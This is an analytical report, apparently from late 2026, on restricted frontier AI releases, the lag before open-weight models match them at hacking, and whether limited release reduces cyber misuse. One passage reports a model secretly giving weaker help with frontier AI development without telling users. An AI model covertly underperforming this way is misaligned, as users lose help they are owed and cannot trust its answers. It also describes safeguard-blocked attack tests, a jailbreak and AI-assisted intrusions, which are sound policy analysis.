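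One test of a company's motives is whether it restricts its own staff. A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it heavily in-house might be cautious, since it can watch its employees more closely, but it also gets all the commercial benefits of secrecy. OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which is harder to explain commercially because the pause slowed its own research and gave its rivals time. But OpenAI could have made the same decision out of fear of legal trouble, so the pause doesn't show whether it cared more about the public or about itself.

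Internal use alone doesn't prove that a company is hoarding its best model. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using a model called "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). To check that explanation, outsiders would need to know how Model 2 compared with the next model Anthropic released and whether Anthropic had enough chips to offer both.

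The timing of a release can help identify a company's motive if only one thing has changed. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had new safeguards, a cheaper model and a share sale approaching, so the date is consistent with almost any motive. If a company had strong safeguards and plenty of spare chips but still refused to sell access to its model, commercial secrecy would be the more likely explanation. If a company kept its restrictions while losing customers to a rival that had released an equally capable model without safeguards, that would suggest a sincere concern about safety.

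When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had the model give weaker help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of requests. It said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but the measure also hampered its competitors. After criticism, it began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8.

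Anthropic's rule covered frontier development in general, including by competitors with good safeguards. Yet Amodei told Bloomberg that he trusted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Judging each developer separately may have been impractical, or Anthropic may have wanted to slow even the ones it trusted. According to Stratechery, Anthropic's leaders sincerely see themselves as the people best placed to build AI safely. If so, they may see no conflict between protecting the public and holding back a rival, and even people inside the company might be unable to say which motive came first.

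Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to put safety before profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. After the share sale, its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors couldn't easily force it to release a model. The same structure would also let the founders keep a model secret for commercial reasons.

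Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow the development of frontier models on its own, beyond some limited steps, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. A company with that plan has a growing commercial reason to keep its best research models for itself, whatever it believes about their dangers.

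## How fast a restricted capability becomes available to everyone

A company that restricts its best model can't stop other developers from building one that is just as good. The public can gain access to the same capability when a company sells an equally capable model or a developer publishes the weights of one. In 2026 companies usually began public sales within days or weeks of a restricted launch, but the public versions lacked the most dangerous abilities. Open weights give everyone those abilities too, and by most measurements they arrive four to seven months after the closed models they match. The lag was once much longer. Cottier counted 23 months from GPT-3 until Meta shared a model as good.

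### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average of percentages wouldn't work, because different models take different tests, and 60% on a hard test can mean more than 90% on an easy one. The index uses a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test at the same time. It assumes that a model's score follows this formula:

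expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting these values to all the known results lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

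The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out on November 18, 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind. A single comparison like this is rough, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi runs from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so if Kimi's true level were two points lower, it would have been more than eight months behind.

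Averages are more reliable. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the lag had grown slightly since January 2026, to four months and 8 points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had been gaining 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. Either the leading companies sped up in early 2026, or the four-month estimate is a little low.

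Evaluators can reach different estimates of how far behind a model is. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI found it level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 still trailed the leader, Claude Fable 5, by 51 points to 60 on the Artificial Analysis index.

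### Why the real lag may be longer

Another method sets thresholds on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart, instead of using a combined score. It counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of just over four months.

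This method, applied in 2026 to 17 tests with about 110 crossings, gives a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or tune their models to do well on familiar tests. Part of the difference may be measurement error, because testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The lag on both kinds of test was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

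A model can also match another on tests without being as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, despite its test scores. They thought Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the summer of 2026, were different because both could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open-weight models took much longer to become commercially useful than the index suggests, though they may be useful now.

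The lag also varies by subject. On Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, a report from September 2026 puts it at about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In July, Kimi K3 was close to the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, but government testers found it far behind at writing attacks on software. Predicting when a particular dangerous ability will spread therefore requires a test of that ability.

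These comparisons mostly exclude models that a company never releases. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. A restricted model can have a score if enough test results are public, and Epoch AI included Claude Mythos Preview in a separate index of hacking ability. The measured lag therefore runs from a model's announcement or release, not from the day its developer first had it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before announcing it, and adding a delay like that would more than double a four-month lag.

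All these methods measure gaps that open-weight models have already closed. They show how long ago closed models first had the abilities of today's best open-weight model, but not how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. An unusually large advance in closed models won't affect the average gap until an open-weight model matches it.

### When open-weight models matched Mythos at hacking

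Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can build a working attack from a flaw, and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic announced the model in April and never opened it to the public, so the date when an open-weight model reached its level shows how long the restriction could have kept that capability from the public.

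The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been tracking how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It tests models on short tasks that require particular skills and on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the ranges. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April.

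The table shows how the next open-weight models compared with the best closed ones.

| Open-weight model | Weights published (2026) | Test | Result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | The Last Ones | 11 of 32 steps on average | 28.5 steps, average for the best American models |
| Kimi K3 | July | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps on average | 28.5 steps, average for the best American models |
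| GLM-5.3 | August | ExploitBench, as reported by Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0%, Mythos 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | A small company network built by AISI | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 2 in 10, Mythos 5 |

Kimi K3 clearly fell short of the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were comparing K3 with what those models can do rather than with what an ordinary customer could get from them.

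People disagree about whether GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, also thought GLM-5.3 had crossed that threshold "by all measures" (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Their agreement carries some weight because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and opposes publishing the weights of models like this, while Lambert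 is much less worried about them. If they are right, the public got access to this level of capability less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

Judging by test results, GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been on Epoch AI's hacking index six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

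Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the clearest match for Mythos 5, in October and published its weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of the small network, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Kimi's three successes in ten attempts on the small network and Mythos 5's two in ten are too close to show which model is better, but they suggest that the two are similar.

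Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights for anyone to download. Mythos 5 is presumably at least as capable as Mythos Preview, so by this test an open-weight model took at most seven to eight months to match the Preview. At least one company therefore reached that level slightly sooner than the six to 12 months Anthropic had predicted in June.

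AISI's networks had no human defenders, and its results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, but two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed it. Martin quotes a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that in 2027 open-weight models will probably have the abilities of today's best closed models.

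### How quickly prices fall

An ability can be available to everyone in principle and still cost too much for most people. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $28 in six months and less than $8 in a year. Some costs fall much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $300 per 1,000 questions in January 2025 and about 40 cents less than 18 months later.

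Open-weight models are often cheaper than the closed models they match. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later. These figures use the developers' advertised prices and exclude harder tasks that a cheap model might fail repeatedly. In its December tests, AISI estimated that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the small company network cost about $42.

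Running a model at home takes longer to become affordable than renting one, because of the hardware it needs. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. A person can therefore expect to rent a given level of ability from a hosting company within months, and to run it at home perhaps half a year after that.

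### How long other countries wait

Where people live can also delay their access. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom.

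These delays rarely affected the best model. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked first on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, after Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in its web app elsewhere. European developers could still use the model through the API from the first day, so businesses could build it into products for the public. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

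GovAI judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, though it had to work from public sources and calls these judgements tentative. Most of these cases involved data protection law, especially the use of personal data in training, and features that handle images, sound or video caused more problems than text features did. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

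Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a public model in the EU or UK. GovAI now thinks American national security policy may be a greater obstacle for Europeans than their own regulations, and cites the June export controls on Fable and Mythos. The problem is more lasting in mainland China and Russia, which the leading American companies don't serve. People there may have to wait until an open-weight model has a given ability before they can legally use it.

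### What could make the lag longer

Almost all the leading open-weight models now come from a few Chinese companies, so anything that slows those companies could lengthen the lag. American export controls already kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese developers could rent them in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in November 2026 that a US rule that took effect on the 19th of that month requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times the same month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely.

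Suppose Moonshot publishes a model that is four months behind, then nothing better for six months. Its best open-weight model will by then be ten months behind. If it waits a year, the lag grows to 16 months. Other developers can fill the gap, as Z.ai did between Moonshot's summer and autumn models, but many of them depend on the same chips. The rule can't slow the spread of models already published, and its effect on new ones may take months to appear because companies train models well before releasing them.

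Limits on distillation could also slow Chinese developers. Kimi K3 was close to the leaders in general ability but far behind them at writing attacks, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. A distilled model learns little about subjects on which the original refuses to answer, and the closed models' safeguards block most advanced hacking requests. However, any delay this caused Moonshot seems to have been short. It matched Mythos 5 at hacking only about four months after publishing K3's weights, even though Anthropic had never sold Mythos 5 to the public.

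The lag would also grow if developers stopped publishing their best models. Meta already has, and Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Even committed open-weight developers no longer always publish at once. Z.ai waited two weeks, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month after the model launched. Chinese officials have discussed keeping the most capable future models at home. But one strong developer is enough to make an ability permanently available, so the lag would grow much this way only if nearly all the companies near the frontier held back together.

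## Whether limited release reduces misuse

A company that restricts its best model usually has several months before an open-weight model matches it. During those months, the restriction can reduce misuse by keeping the model away from attackers. It can also reduce misuse afterwards, but only if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

### When sharing helps attackers more than defenders

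*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed a way to judge whether publishing research makes misuse more or less likely. It followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. Researchers in that field usually report a flaw privately to the software maker, wait for a repair, and then publish.

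Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it another way. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. For a hacking model, the zone probably includes competent criminal gangs. A beginner might not know what to do with the model's output, and a large intelligence agency might already have equally good tools.

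Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, a good fix exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software meets all three conditions well, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and updates install it automatically.

Knowledge is much less useful for defence in biology. Knowing how to make a dangerous virus does little to protect anyone from it, and some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted decades of work on vaccines. Persuasion is hard to defend against for a different reason. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to get money from his company. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor ordinary calls to use it, and attackers can train their own systems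 to avoid detection.

Some computers are hard to fix, like the door locks in Shevlane and Dafoe's example. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. An old controller in a water plant may be almost as hard to update.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase harm in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, leaving out benefits such as economic growth. They also rejected the argument that researchers may as well publish because somebody else soon will, and thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

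If they are right about software, a head start helps defenders most in cybersecurity, and cybersecurity was the main reason companies gave for restricting models in 2026. In biology, a delay of a few months prevents misuse during those months but leaves people almost as vulnerable when it ends. That is a reason to restrict dangerous biological abilities for as long as possible rather than release them on a timetable.

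### A simple model of the head start

The head start lasts until the first of three events: a developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, the restricted model leaks, or the company makes the ability generally available. Suppose that defenders fix a share p of the remaining flaws each month, and that the head start lasts t months. Then

share of flaws fixed = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 85% are left after one month, 72% after two, 61% after three and 52% after four. Defenders with a four-month head start would therefore fix about 48% of the original flaws. The table shows the results for other assumed monthly fix rates and head start lengths.

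| Remaining flaws fixed each month | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 30% | 46% |
| 15% | 15% | 48% | 68% | 86% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 92% | 99% |

Doubling the repair rate from 15% to 30% during a four-month head start removes more flaws than extending the head start to seven months at the old rate. A company may therefore reduce later misuse more by paying for repairs than by delaying its release.

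The risk of a leak shortens the average head start. If the model has a 10% chance of leaking at the end of each month, the average share of flaws fixed within four months falls from 48% to 42%.

An attacker may need only one flaw, so removing half the flaws may prevent fewer than half the attacks. If a system has two serious flaws, each with a 48% chance of repair, the chance that defenders fix both is about 23%. With ten such flaws, the chance that they fix all ten is less than one in a thousand. A short head start is therefore much more useful for well-tested software with few serious flaws left than for neglected software with many.

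The formula assumes that defenders can find every flaw the model would reveal to an attacker, and that programmers add no new ones. Both assumptions make the head start look better than it would be in practice. A flaw counts as fixed only once users have installed the repair.

### How many flaws defenders have fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has found flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them. Anthropic scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count of reports and repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

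| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates maintainers fixed 532 flaws, or about 100 a month, while roughly 3,000 reports on average were waiting for a fix. At that rate of just over 3% a month, maintainers would fix about 13% of the flaws during a four-month head start. The estimate is rough because some of the reports are false alarms and Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November. But maintainers hadn't yet heard about most of the possible flaws, so the rate for everything Anthropic's models found is lower still.

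Checking and patching flaws by hand causes most of the delay. Outside security firms reproduce a suspected flaw and judge its severity before Anthropic reports it, unless the maintainers have asked for unchecked reports. The maintainers, often volunteers, then have to write and release a patch. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

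Companies have fixed flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers have. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers using Claude Security, a code-scanning product that then ran on the public model Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in seven months with help from restricted models. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for volunteers. This suggests that a weaker model can do more good than a stronger one when its users can fix the flaws themselves rather than wait for others to do it.

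Outsiders can't check most of Glasswing's results because they concern private software. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, partners confirmed at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as high, because only some partners answered its survey. But the total includes flaws whether or not partners fixed them. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this lack of detail, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called it "a big problem" that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures.

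VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower total of 217 fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but its number is genuine. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two counts and finds that Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 flaws as "fixed", while maintainers have released patches for 629. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, although neither shows how many users have installed the patches.

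The ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also cited these duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, which would mean the restriction was protecting knowledge that outsiders already had. But duplicates of this kind don't show what anyone else knew.

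VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and had so far learned of attacks using only two of them. The restriction could have worked, either because maintainers repaired the flaws in time or because attackers without Mythos couldn't exploit them. It could also have achieved little, if most of the flaws are of little value to attackers.

Other programmes report repairs as their main result. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, said in October that its Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). That is far below Glasswing's 129,000 but of the same order as the 629 open-source fixes that followed Anthropic's reports.

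### Unauthorised access to Mythos

A few people outside Glasswing were reportedly using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group gained access with the help of a worker at an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg reported that they had used the model continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when it published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

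The group gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could cut off that access once it discovered it. Leaked weights would have permanently ended the head start. But the company apparently didn't notice for two weeks, and a criminal group could have done a lot in that time.

David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, wasn't surprised. He thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each new member made a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of a leak in any month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 5% with 50 organisations and about 18% with 200, roughly Glasswing's size after its June expansion. Lindner also told Fortune that China must already have the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this breach.

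Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. With that many users, some leaks are almost certain. Vetting could still keep out most attackers, but Anthropic would have to rely much more on monitoring to catch the rest.

### Government tests of Mythos

Restricting Mythos would prevent little misuse if public models could do almost everything it can. Government tests suggest it was a real advance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks a year earlier. Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed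 an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts, the same as the April version of Mythos. The networks had no active defenders, so these tests are good evidence only that Mythos could take over a small, poorly protected network after getting inside.

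American agencies tried Anthropic's Mythos model on their own systems. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of them "not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. If the account is accurate, limited release let officials learn of the weaknesses before an enemy with an equally good model could use them, as its supporters wanted.

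### Attempts to reproduce Mythos's findings

The security company AISLE tested whether cheaper models could detect the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company isolated the relevant code and prompted each model to look for security problems. All eight models found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a small open-weight one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder to detect. One open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, explained it fully, Moonshot's Kimi K2 came close, and another model classified the code as secure.

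Choosing the right piece of code is much of the work, because an operating system has millions of lines. AISLE had already chosen the code, and it gave the models helpful facts about how that code fitted into the system. Fort acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show open-weight models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves. When AISLE asked how to exploit the flaw, the models gave plausible plans, but AISLE didn't test the plans, and none of the models found the method that Mythos had used.

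The models also raised many false alarms. AISLE tested six of them three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are faulty. If a model flagged all ten and 5% of the others, someone would have to sort the ten real flaws from about 500 false alarms.

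AISLE sells a system that does this checking, and Fort argues that such a system matters more than the model inside it. Fort offers some evidence in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which reports that the company's system found three flaws in FreeBSD that Anthropic's earlier scan with Mythos had missed. This doesn't show that AISLE's system would have found everything Mythos did.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla found 271 with Mythos Preview, about 12 times as many, but a longer or more expensive search could explain part of the increase. Epoch AI raised the same problem with industry-wide figures. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic's free usage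 also allowed more searching, so a better model may explain only part of the rise.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain and might be mainly fewer false alarms. Attackers could already search for flaws with public models, so blocking that ability in Mythos prevents less misuse than blocking its ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Defenders also need to find flaws more often than they need to build attacks. A company could therefore let ordinary customers search for flaws and reserve attack-building for vetted users, without giving attackers much they don't already have.

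### Misuse of models that anyone can use

Criminals and government hackers have misused generally available models despite the models' safeguards. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. That November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work in that campaign.

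In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and poorly protected login pages, and moved on when a target was well defended. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report similarly found that most of the groups the company had banned were using AI to speed up familiar methods.

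None of these campaigns needed a model as capable as Mythos, so restricting the newest models wouldn't have stopped them. Better passwords and timely software updates would have prevented much of the damage in the case Amazon described. But the reports also show that attackers adopt public models quickly and that safeguards sometimes fail, which makes it more likely that some attackers would misuse a much stronger model if they could get it.

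Threat reports can't show how common misuse is. A company counts only the misuse it detects, which excludes misuse of open-weight models on other people's machines, and it chooses which cases to publish. A rise in reported cases may mean more attacks, more users or better detection. The reports are still useful evidence for keeping models behind an API, because Anthropic found both of its 2025 cases through its own monitoring and closed the accounts.

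### What restriction costs defenders

Restricting a model to keep it from attackers also keeps it from most of the people they attack. Suppose members of a restricted programme look after 60% of the world's flawed software and fix 15% of its remaining flaws each month, while everyone else fixes 5% of theirs. After four months, 36% of all the flaws have been fixed, compared with 48% if everyone could work at the members' rate. Excluding the other defenders makes the restriction less valuable, but it is still worthwhile if attackers with the model would do more damage in those months than the flaws left unfixed would allow later.

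Lindner expected small companies to suffer disproportionately because they can't keep up with attacks that AI makes faster. More than 100 security experts made a similar complaint after a jailbreak led the US government to issue an order in June that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone. In a letter reported by the Associated Press, they called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and warned that it was dangerous to take such tools away from defenders without a good reason.

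Defenders who pass a company's checks can still find their work blocked. Anthropic tested its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The Hacker News reports these results:

| Type of access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | Not reported |
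| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

Blocking complete attacks is sensible for people who are supposed to do only defensive work, so blocking the 46 tasks wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a defender who needs to prove that several small flaws combine into a serious one may have to apply for the higher level, which is closed to individuals. The safeguards at that level prevented nothing in this test, so protection against a dishonest member depends entirely on vetting and monitoring.

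Open-source maintainers have to check reported flaws even when they never asked for access. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for many other programs, checked five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and found that only one was real, and it was of low severity. VulnCheck later counted 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanning service. The maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, accepted six as low severity and not yet judged nine. Cornelißen notes that in late October curl stopped accepting private reports of minor flaws because it was receiving so many from all sources. Checking false alarms leaves maintainers less time to fix dangerous flaws. In the simple model, a large number of poor reports lowers the repair rate, which can cancel the benefit of a longer head start.

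### The missing comparison

Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The absence of a catastrophe since then doesn't show that limiting access worked, because there might not have been one anyway. Sceptics have noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly without disaster, even though it performed about as well as Mythos on several tests. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos and that the version Glasswing members received was much better at building attacks, so the GPT-5.5 release is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos had been unrestricted.

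Anthropic kept the model from the public and, at the same time, gave it to important defenders, paid for much of their use and hired firms to check the results. Spending the same money on public models might have led to some of the same repairs. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the subsidy.

The open-weight models published since August may provide a better test. If Glasswing's head start worked, attackers using GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro should have less success against software that members scanned early than against similar software that nobody scanned. But Anthropic chose its partners for their importance, and large companies usually have better security teams, so their software might resist attacks better even if Mythos hadn't helped.

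A company could avoid that problem by using a lottery when more qualified organisations apply than it can admit at once. It could choose at random who gets access first, then compare how many serious flaws each group fixed and how many successful attacks each group suffered. For the comparison to be useful, the organisations still waiting would have to report both in the same way as those with access.

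## Whether the strongest models will stay inside the companies

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before selected defenders got the model, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Every frontier model goes through a period when only its developer can use it. Some researchers expect that period to lengthen until the best models never leave the company, while others expect competition to keep it short.

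### The two forecasts

The best argument that the strongest models will stay inside the companies depends on a feedback loop in AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company whose model could do their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. It could use them to build a better model, which would do the next round of research faster, so the leading company would pull further ahead. That lead might soon be worth far more than the income from customers, and selling the model would give rivals the same researchers.

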